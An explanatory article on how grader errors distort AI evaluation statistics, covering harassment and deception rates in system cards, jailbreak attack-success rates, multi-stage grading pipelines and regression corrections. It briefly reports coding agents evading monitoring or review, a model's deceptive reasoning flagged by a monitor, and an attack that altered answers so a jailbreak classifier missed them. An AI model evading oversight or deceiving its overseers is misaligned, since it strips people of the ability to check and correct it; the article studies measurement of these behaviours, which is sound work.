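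The card also estimates that an automated labeller would mark 0.056% of GPT-5.5's conversation turns as potential harassment. This is a reasonable estimate of how often the labeller would flag a turn, though OpenAI warns that such estimates sometimes have "significant biases". To treat it as a rate of actual harassment, a reader would need evidence that false alarms don't explain it, such as a test in which the labeller flagged none of more than 5,000 harmless turns. Elsewhere in the card, GPT-5.5 seemed to do worse than its predecessor on hateful content, but OpenAI looked at individual answers and found that requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow, had caused the low score.

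*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organisation Transluce, gives error bars. Transluce used Claude Opus 5 to grade coding sessions and found severe evasion of monitoring or review in 1.9% of 4,990 public sessions and 0.0% of 3,671 sessions from its own staff. An ordinary 95% interval for the 1.9% figure runs from about 1.5% to 2.3%. Transluce refined the grader's instructions on 100 random sessions, compared the results with a small hand-labelled set, and had GPT-5.6 Sol challenge every severe verdict. It reports no error rates from these checks.

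On their own, 100 harmless sessions without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3%, which is more than the measured 1.9%. The score of almost zero on 3,671 staff sessions is better evidence. A raw score can't be far below the false-alarm rate, so the grader must rarely raise false alarms on sessions like those. Public sessions may be harder to judge, but missed cases seem the bigger concern, because GPT-5.6 Sol checked only severe verdicts and the grader was instructed to resolve doubts about severity in the agent's favour. If the grader caught 70% of severe cases, the true rate would be 2.7%, outside the ordinary interval.

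Variation between users may matter even more. One user accounted for 41 of the severe cases, and without those cases the rate would fall to about 1.1%. An interval meant to apply to coding agents in general should therefore come from resampling users instead of sessions.

Precision and sensitivity figures can mislead if they come from another model's answers. According to AEI, a US think tank, OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 reported that a monitor flagged deceptive reasoning in 2.1% of responses, down from 4.8% for the earlier model o3. The monitor's precision (the share of flags that are right) was 81%, and its sensitivity was 84%. If both figures describe GPT-5's own responses, the corrected rate is 2.1% × 0.81/0.84, or 2.0%, because false alarms and misses almost cancel. But precision falls as the behaviour becomes rarer. If OpenAI measured the 81% precision on o3's responses instead,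 the monitor's false-alarm rate would be just under 1%, and GPT-5's corrected rate would be about 1.4%.

Evaluators can account for grader error with little extra work. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models for authoritarian leanings, corrects its scores for the grader's error rates. It resamples both the human-labelled answers and the models' responses, so its intervals include the uncertainty from both.

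### Attack success rates from different graders

Developers and researchers often measure resistance to jailbreaks by the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which an attack works. Rates from different graders are usually not comparable. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated graders with human majority votes on 596 answers. A purpose-built classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a sensitivity of 0.974, so it would count about 117 successes for every 100 real ones. Three general language models had sensitivities from 0.06 to 0.65, and the least sensitive would count only six or seven successes for every 100 real ones.

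The paper recommends correcting success rates for the grader's precision. This would help with the classifier, but it would lower the least sensitive grader's count even further, because it removes false alarms without adding missed successes. An attacker can also target the grader. With access to the classifier's weights, the researchers altered answers so that it missed 21 of 30 successes it had previously flagged with confidence.

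Even with a single grader, attack success rates can mislead when the grader's error rates differ between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which attacks on two models each succeed half the time and the grader is right on 80% of each model's answers, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. In a real case the paper cites, two graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. The paper also notes that attacks using strings of nonsense text may produce garbled answers that graders wrongly count as successes.

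The number of attempts matters just as much, because many studies count a request as a success if any of several answers is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack, which had 392 attempts per request, and 31% for an older one, which had only one. When they asked Llama 2 7B the original harmful questions 50 times each at a high temperature, they got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in another study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different grader.

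*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance of success on each attempt. A 1% chance per attempt therefore becomes about 60% after 90 attempts. False alarms accumulate in the same way. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent, a model that never gives a harmful answer would appear to fail on 39% of requests after 50 attempts and 98% after 392. An attack that stops at the first flagged answer can also miss a real success that would have come later. Checking the flagged answer for each request by hand would expose most of these false successes.

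Correcting for error rates can make two graders' results comparable if both aim to apply the same definition of harm and people have measured each grader's errors on the models and attacks in question. It can't help if the definitions differ or the requests aren't really harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from one study. Complying would clearly have broken OpenAI's rules for only one of them. Seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed, so a high attack success rate on these requests is weak evidence about safety, even if the grader is accurate.

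## Carrying error through pipelines with several automated stages

Many evaluations have more than one automated step between the model's answers and the result. For example, a cheap classifier might pick out conversations worth grading, a stronger model might label them, and an analyst might then look for trends in the labels. Errors at any stage affect everything after it, and the final error bars often don't account for most of these errors.

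### A filter in front of the grader

Suppose the developer in the running example saves money by putting a filter in front of the grader. The filter passes on 80% of harmful answers and 20% of harmless ones. If 300 of the 2,000 answers are harmful, 60 of them never reach the grader, so the measured rate of harm would be 12% instead of 15% even with a perfect grader.

Multiplying the rates of each stage gives the rates for the whole chain only if the stages make mistakes independently, but language models often misjudge the same answers. Suppose the first stage flags 80% of harmful answers and 20% of harmless ones, and the grader catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones. If their mistakes were independent, the chain would catch 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the harmful answers and wrongly flag 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the harmless ones.

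Suppose half the harmful answers are veiled. The filter passes on 60% of these and the grader catches 80% of them, while both stages catch all the obvious ones. Suppose also that a fifth of the harmless answers look harmful, perhaps because they give medical advice. Each stage mistakes 60% of those for harmful, but only 10% of the other harmless answers. These assumptions change the chain's error rates even though each stage's own error rates stay the same as before.

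| | Independent mistakes | Shared difficult answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers flagged | 72% | 74% |
| Harmless answers flagged | 4% | 8% |
| Raw score | 14.2% | 17.9% |

The chain catches slightly more harmful answers than multiplication predicts, because the filter has already dropped some of the answers the grader would miss. But it also wrongly flags twice as many harmless answers as multiplication predicts. The true rate is 15%, but a developer who corrected the raw score of 17.9% with the multiplied rates would get 20.4%, just above the promised limit of 20%.

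Multiplying the stages' rates is valid if the developer measures the grader's error rates on answers that have passed the filter. The grader flags 92.5% of the harmful answers in that group and 40% of the harmless ones, and multiplying these by the filter's rates gives the correct overall rates of 74% and 8%. The grader's specificity is 0.8 on a random sample but only 0.6 on answers that pass the filter, because the filter has removed most of the harmless answers that are easy to grade.

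### Labelling each stage or the whole chain

The developer can have people label a random sample of the original answers, including those that the filter would drop, and compare the labels with the chain's final verdicts. This avoids having to work out how the stages interact. Alternatively, the developer can have people label answers from each stage separately. The table compares three ways to use 200 labels, assuming that the analysis combines the rates of harm among flagged, cleared and dropped answers.

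| Answers labelled | What the labels measure | Standard error of the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 at random from the original 2,000 | The true rate and the whole chain's errors | 0.020 |
| 67 flagged, 23 cleared by the grader, 110 dropped by the filter | The same, with more detail on each stage | 0.019 |
| 200 that passed the filter | The grader's errors on those answers | None, because nobody has checked the dropped answers |

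The best split in the second row gives more than half the labels to answers that the filter dropped. Only 4% of those are harmful, but there are 1,420 of them, so a small error in that percentage matters. Labels chosen this way need weights, which can make a large difference. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations, the two authors labelled equal numbers of conversations that a model had marked as completed, partly completed and not completed, and agreed with the model on 52% and 39% of them. Weighting by how common each verdict was raised these agreement rates to 72% and 81%.

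Labels on the original answers also remain useful if the developer replaces the filter or the grader, since the new chain can process the same answers. Labels on filtered answers lose much of their value when the filter changes. End-to-end labelling also works for chains without a filter. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a model first summarised each conversation and then used the summary to help label it. Comparing the final labels with those of two human coders accounts for mistakes in both steps.

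To carry uncertainty through the chain, the developer can bootstrap the original answers, keeping each answer's filter decision, grader verdict and any human label together, and rerun the whole analysis on each resample, including any final regression. If different studies validated the two stages, the developer can instead draw plausible error rates for the filter and for the grader on filtered answers, multiply them, correct the raw score, and repeat the process thousands of times.

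With 200 random answers to validate the filter and another 200 filtered answers to validate the grader, simulation would give a standard error of about 0.029. Holding the filter's rates fixed would give 0.018, which is much too small. Labelling 400 random answers end to end would give 0.026 with the same error-rate correction, so checking the stages separately is slightly less precise, but it lets the developer see which stage to improve.

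### Tracing the errors in a study of Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a chain like this to study whether conversations with Anthropic's model Claude could distort people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025 and kept 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 rated how severe the risk was in those, then checked the moderate and severe cases for signs that the distortion had actually happened.

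The study found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. In 0.048%, users appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs, with a 95% interval from 0.045% to 0.052%. The study uses Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions, which account only for the uncertainty from randomly sampling conversations.

| Source of uncertainty | Evidence in the study | Included in the intervals? |
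|---|---|---|
| Choice of conversations | Random sample of 1.5 million | Yes |
| Cases dropped by the screener | Haiku and Opus both judged 5,000 conversations | No |
| Errors in severity ratings | One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales | No |
| Errors in detecting actual distortion | A handful of positive examples | No |

In the 5,000 conversations, the screener dropped 11.7% of those that Opus considered a moderate or severe risk. If it dropped severe cases at the same rate, correcting for the dropped cases would raise the 0.076% to 0.086%, which is outside an ordinary interval of about 0.072% to 0.080%.

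The 11.7% could be wrong in either direction, because Opus decided which dropped conversations were real cases. Cases that both models missed aren't counted, and Opus's false alarms count as the screener's misses. In the running example, the same check would suggest the filter dropped 41% of harmful answers, when it really dropped 20%. The 5,000 conversations also came from users who had given feedback, and the screener dropped 78% of those, compared with 93% of the main sample.

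False alarms are a bigger concern. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of the screened conversations as severe, it would produce about 1,100 false cases, nearly all of the roughly 1,140 found. Fifty human-rated conversations are too few to rule this out. Opus's ratings were within one level of the human's 96% of the time but matched exactly only 74% of the time, and a one-level error between moderate and severe changes the count of severe cases. The screener does help, because without it a false-alarm rate of 0.076% would have been enough to explain the result.

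The study's broad claim that severe cases occur in fewer than one in a thousand conversations is more secure than its intervals. The claim would be false only if the pipeline missed more than about a quarter of severe cases and had few false alarms to offset them. Human review could test this, but it would be expensive. Reviewers would have to label about 37,000 dropped conversations and find no severe cases to show that the dropped conversations contain fewer than a tenth as many severe cases as the study reported.

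Smaller usage studies can have much larger errors. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) checked its labels on 194 conversations from four countries. The classifier found 78% of the real cases of "expressing", as opposed to asking or doing, but only 35% of the conversations it labeled "expressing" were real cases. The study sensibly treats the measured share of "expressing" as an upper bound. Multiplying that share by 0.35/0.78 would cut it by more than half, but the corrected figure would be very uncertain with so few labels.

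### When the graded label is the outcome

Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate and severe risks appeared to rise in conversations with user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. They warn that the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. A change in the grader's error rates could also create a false trend or hide a real one.

If the error rates stay constant, the measured difference in harm rates is the true difference multiplied by J, or 0.7 in the running example, just as when comparing two models. *Logistic regression*, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, measures effects as ratios of odds, which shrink more than differences do. If harm rises from 10% in short conversations to 20% in long ones, the true odds of harm are 2.25 times as high in long conversations, but the odds of a flag are only 1.39 times as high.

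Error rates that change with the predictor can reverse the result. Suppose the true rate of harm falls from 18% to 12% over a year, but conversations get longer and the grader's specificity falls from 0.85 to 0.75. The raw score would rise from 28.5% to 32.8%.

*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) gives a real example of classifier error changing a regression result, using 448,000 comments on news sites. Google's Perspective classifier agreed with human labels of toxicity on 92% of comments, but it was more likely to wrongly label comments as toxic if they mentioned racial or ethnic identity. A regression on the classifier's labels associated more likes with slightly lower toxicity, while a regression on the human labels detected no relationship.

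Researchers can check whether errors differ between the groups they compare. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a field experiment with two chatbot personas, had people label 1,600 sessions. The error rate was 16.3% for one persona and 16.0% for the other. The similar rates are reassuring, but the difference between them has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, and equal overall error rates can hide opposite changes in sensitivity and specificity. The experiment also used the labels to group users by intent and compare the persona's effect across those groups, which makes the label a predictor.

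### When the graded label is a predictor

Suppose the developer wants to know how harmful answers affect user ratings, and a harmful answer lowers the rating by one point. In the running example, 44% of flagged answers and 2% of passed ones are harmful. Flagged answers would then be rated only 0.42 points lower on average than passed ones, even if the grader's mistakes were unrelated to the ratings. The effect shrinks more here than when the grader's label is the outcome, where the factor was 0.7, and the amount of shrinkage depends on the true rate of harmful answers as well as on the grader.

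A graded label also works poorly as a control. Suppose 25% of long answers and 5% of short ones are harmful, and length itself has no effect on ratings. Among flagged answers, 60% of the long ones would really be harmful but only 19% of the short ones. Length would therefore appear to lower ratings by about 0.4 points, even among flagged answers. Errors in a predictor can thus make a different variable appear to have an effect, so they do not always make results more cautious.

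*Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in economics, for classifiers that become more accurate as data sets grow, so that the bias stays about as large as the sampling error. Ordinary confidence intervals then have the right width but the wrong centre. This differs from Pagan's two-step problem, where the estimate is centred correctly but the standard error is too small. With a less accurate grader, like the one in the running example, the bias is much larger, and the uncertainty in correcting it also matters.

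They suggest either fitting the labels and the regression in one joint model or subtracting an estimate of the bias, calculated using a false-positive rate from human labels. They tried subtracting the bias with a very accurate classifier that identified remote work in job advertisements. When they regressed wages on its labels separately for each occupation, most of the uncorrected estimates fell outside the corrected intervals.

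### Design-based supervised learning

When the graded label is the outcome, *design-based supervised learning* (DSL) corrects the regression without assuming anything about how the grader's errors behave. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced it for social scientists who label documents with language models. It has four steps:

1. Choose documents for human labelling at random, with a known probability π for each document. The probability can vary but can't be zero.
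2. Fit a model that predicts the human label from the grader's verdict and the regression's predictors. Use cross-fitting, so that no document's own label affects its prediction, g.
3. Give each document a *pseudo-outcome*. This is g if nobody labelled it, and g + (human label − g)/π if somebody did.
4. Run the regression on the pseudo-outcomes, with standard errors that reflect how much they vary.

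In the running example, suppose each of the 2,000 answers has a 10% chance of being labelled by a person. A flagged answer that nobody labels gets a pseudo-outcome of 0.44. A flagged answer that is labelled gets 0.44 + 0.56/0.1 = 6.0 if it is harmful and 0.44 − 0.44/0.1 = −4.0 if it is harmless. These values average to the right rate in any group, though they make no sense for single answers. If g is too high for long answers, the human labels on long answers correct the average downward. The pseudo-outcome has the same form as the active-labelling estimate that Angelopoulos and colleagues use for an average score.

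In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate gave 95% intervals with only 40% coverage when the regression treated them as correct. DSL restored the coverage. Egami and colleagues also predicted the topic of 10,000 bills in the US Congress from traits of the politicians who proposed them, using topic labels from GPT-3. DSL's typical error was 14% lower than the error from using the human labels alone, and 31% lower when GPT-3 was given five examples first. The method needs all the documents to be available before labelling starts, and it treats the human labels as correct.

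Later tests have been less consistent. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared DSL with prediction-powered inference (PPI) on four data sets. DSL was more accurate on average, but on one data set, about misinformation, it did worse than both PPI and the expert labels alone, and the researchers could not explain why. Both corrections became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. An evaluator with few labels should therefore compare DSL's interval with the interval from human labels alone before relying on it.

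*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping a language model's probability for every category, instead of only its top choice, can make the corrected regression more precise. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, address projects in which ordinary coders label some documents and an expert decides the final label for only some of those. They use the expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels, then use the corrected labels to correct the grader's.

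In their experiments, this kept coverage at the intended level and reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's decisions. The expert has to review some documents on which the coders agree, because two coders can make the same mistake. The weights also multiply, so if coders label a tenth of the documents and the expert reviews a quarter of those, each expert decision stands for 40 documents.

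### How often the choice of grader changes the conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labels from language models lead researchers to a wrong conclusion, defined as one that differs from the conclusion based on human labels. They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from social science with several prompts each. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

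The error rate, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. GPT-4o found a difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none, and missed 32% of the differences they did show. Accurate labels only partly protected against wrong conclusions. On one task, some labels scored 0.93 out of 1 on a common measure of accuracy but still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

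These rates probably overstate the risk from current graders, since all the models date from 2025 or earlier. The human-label results also contain chance error. A real effect that is just large enough to reach significance on average would fail to reach it in about half of equally good data sets. This explains some of the errors near the usual threshold of p = 0.05, where the error rate approached 70%, but wrong conclusions were also common far from that threshold.

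A researcher could usually get the result they wanted by choosing a particular model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. For 68% of those with a real difference, at least one combination produced a significant result in the opposite direction. Baumann and colleagues therefore ask researchers to choose their models and prompts in advance and report every combination they try.

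They also tested replacing some of the model's labels with human ones. Without further correction, this still gave false positives in at least 30% of cases. DSL and a related method brought the rate down to about that of human labels alone, but missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than the uncorrected mixture. That comparison unfairly favors the mixture, because a test that often finds differences where none exist will also find more of the real ones. Comparing the corrections with human labels alone is fairer, and with 1,000 labels, the human labels alone gave the best balance between false positives and missed differences.

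This seems to contradict the gains that Egami and colleagues found. The results probably differ because many of these tasks were hard for the models, so their labels added little information, while fitting the correction added noise. Even with a correction, a researcher can exploit chance variation between graders by trying twenty and reporting only the most favourable result.
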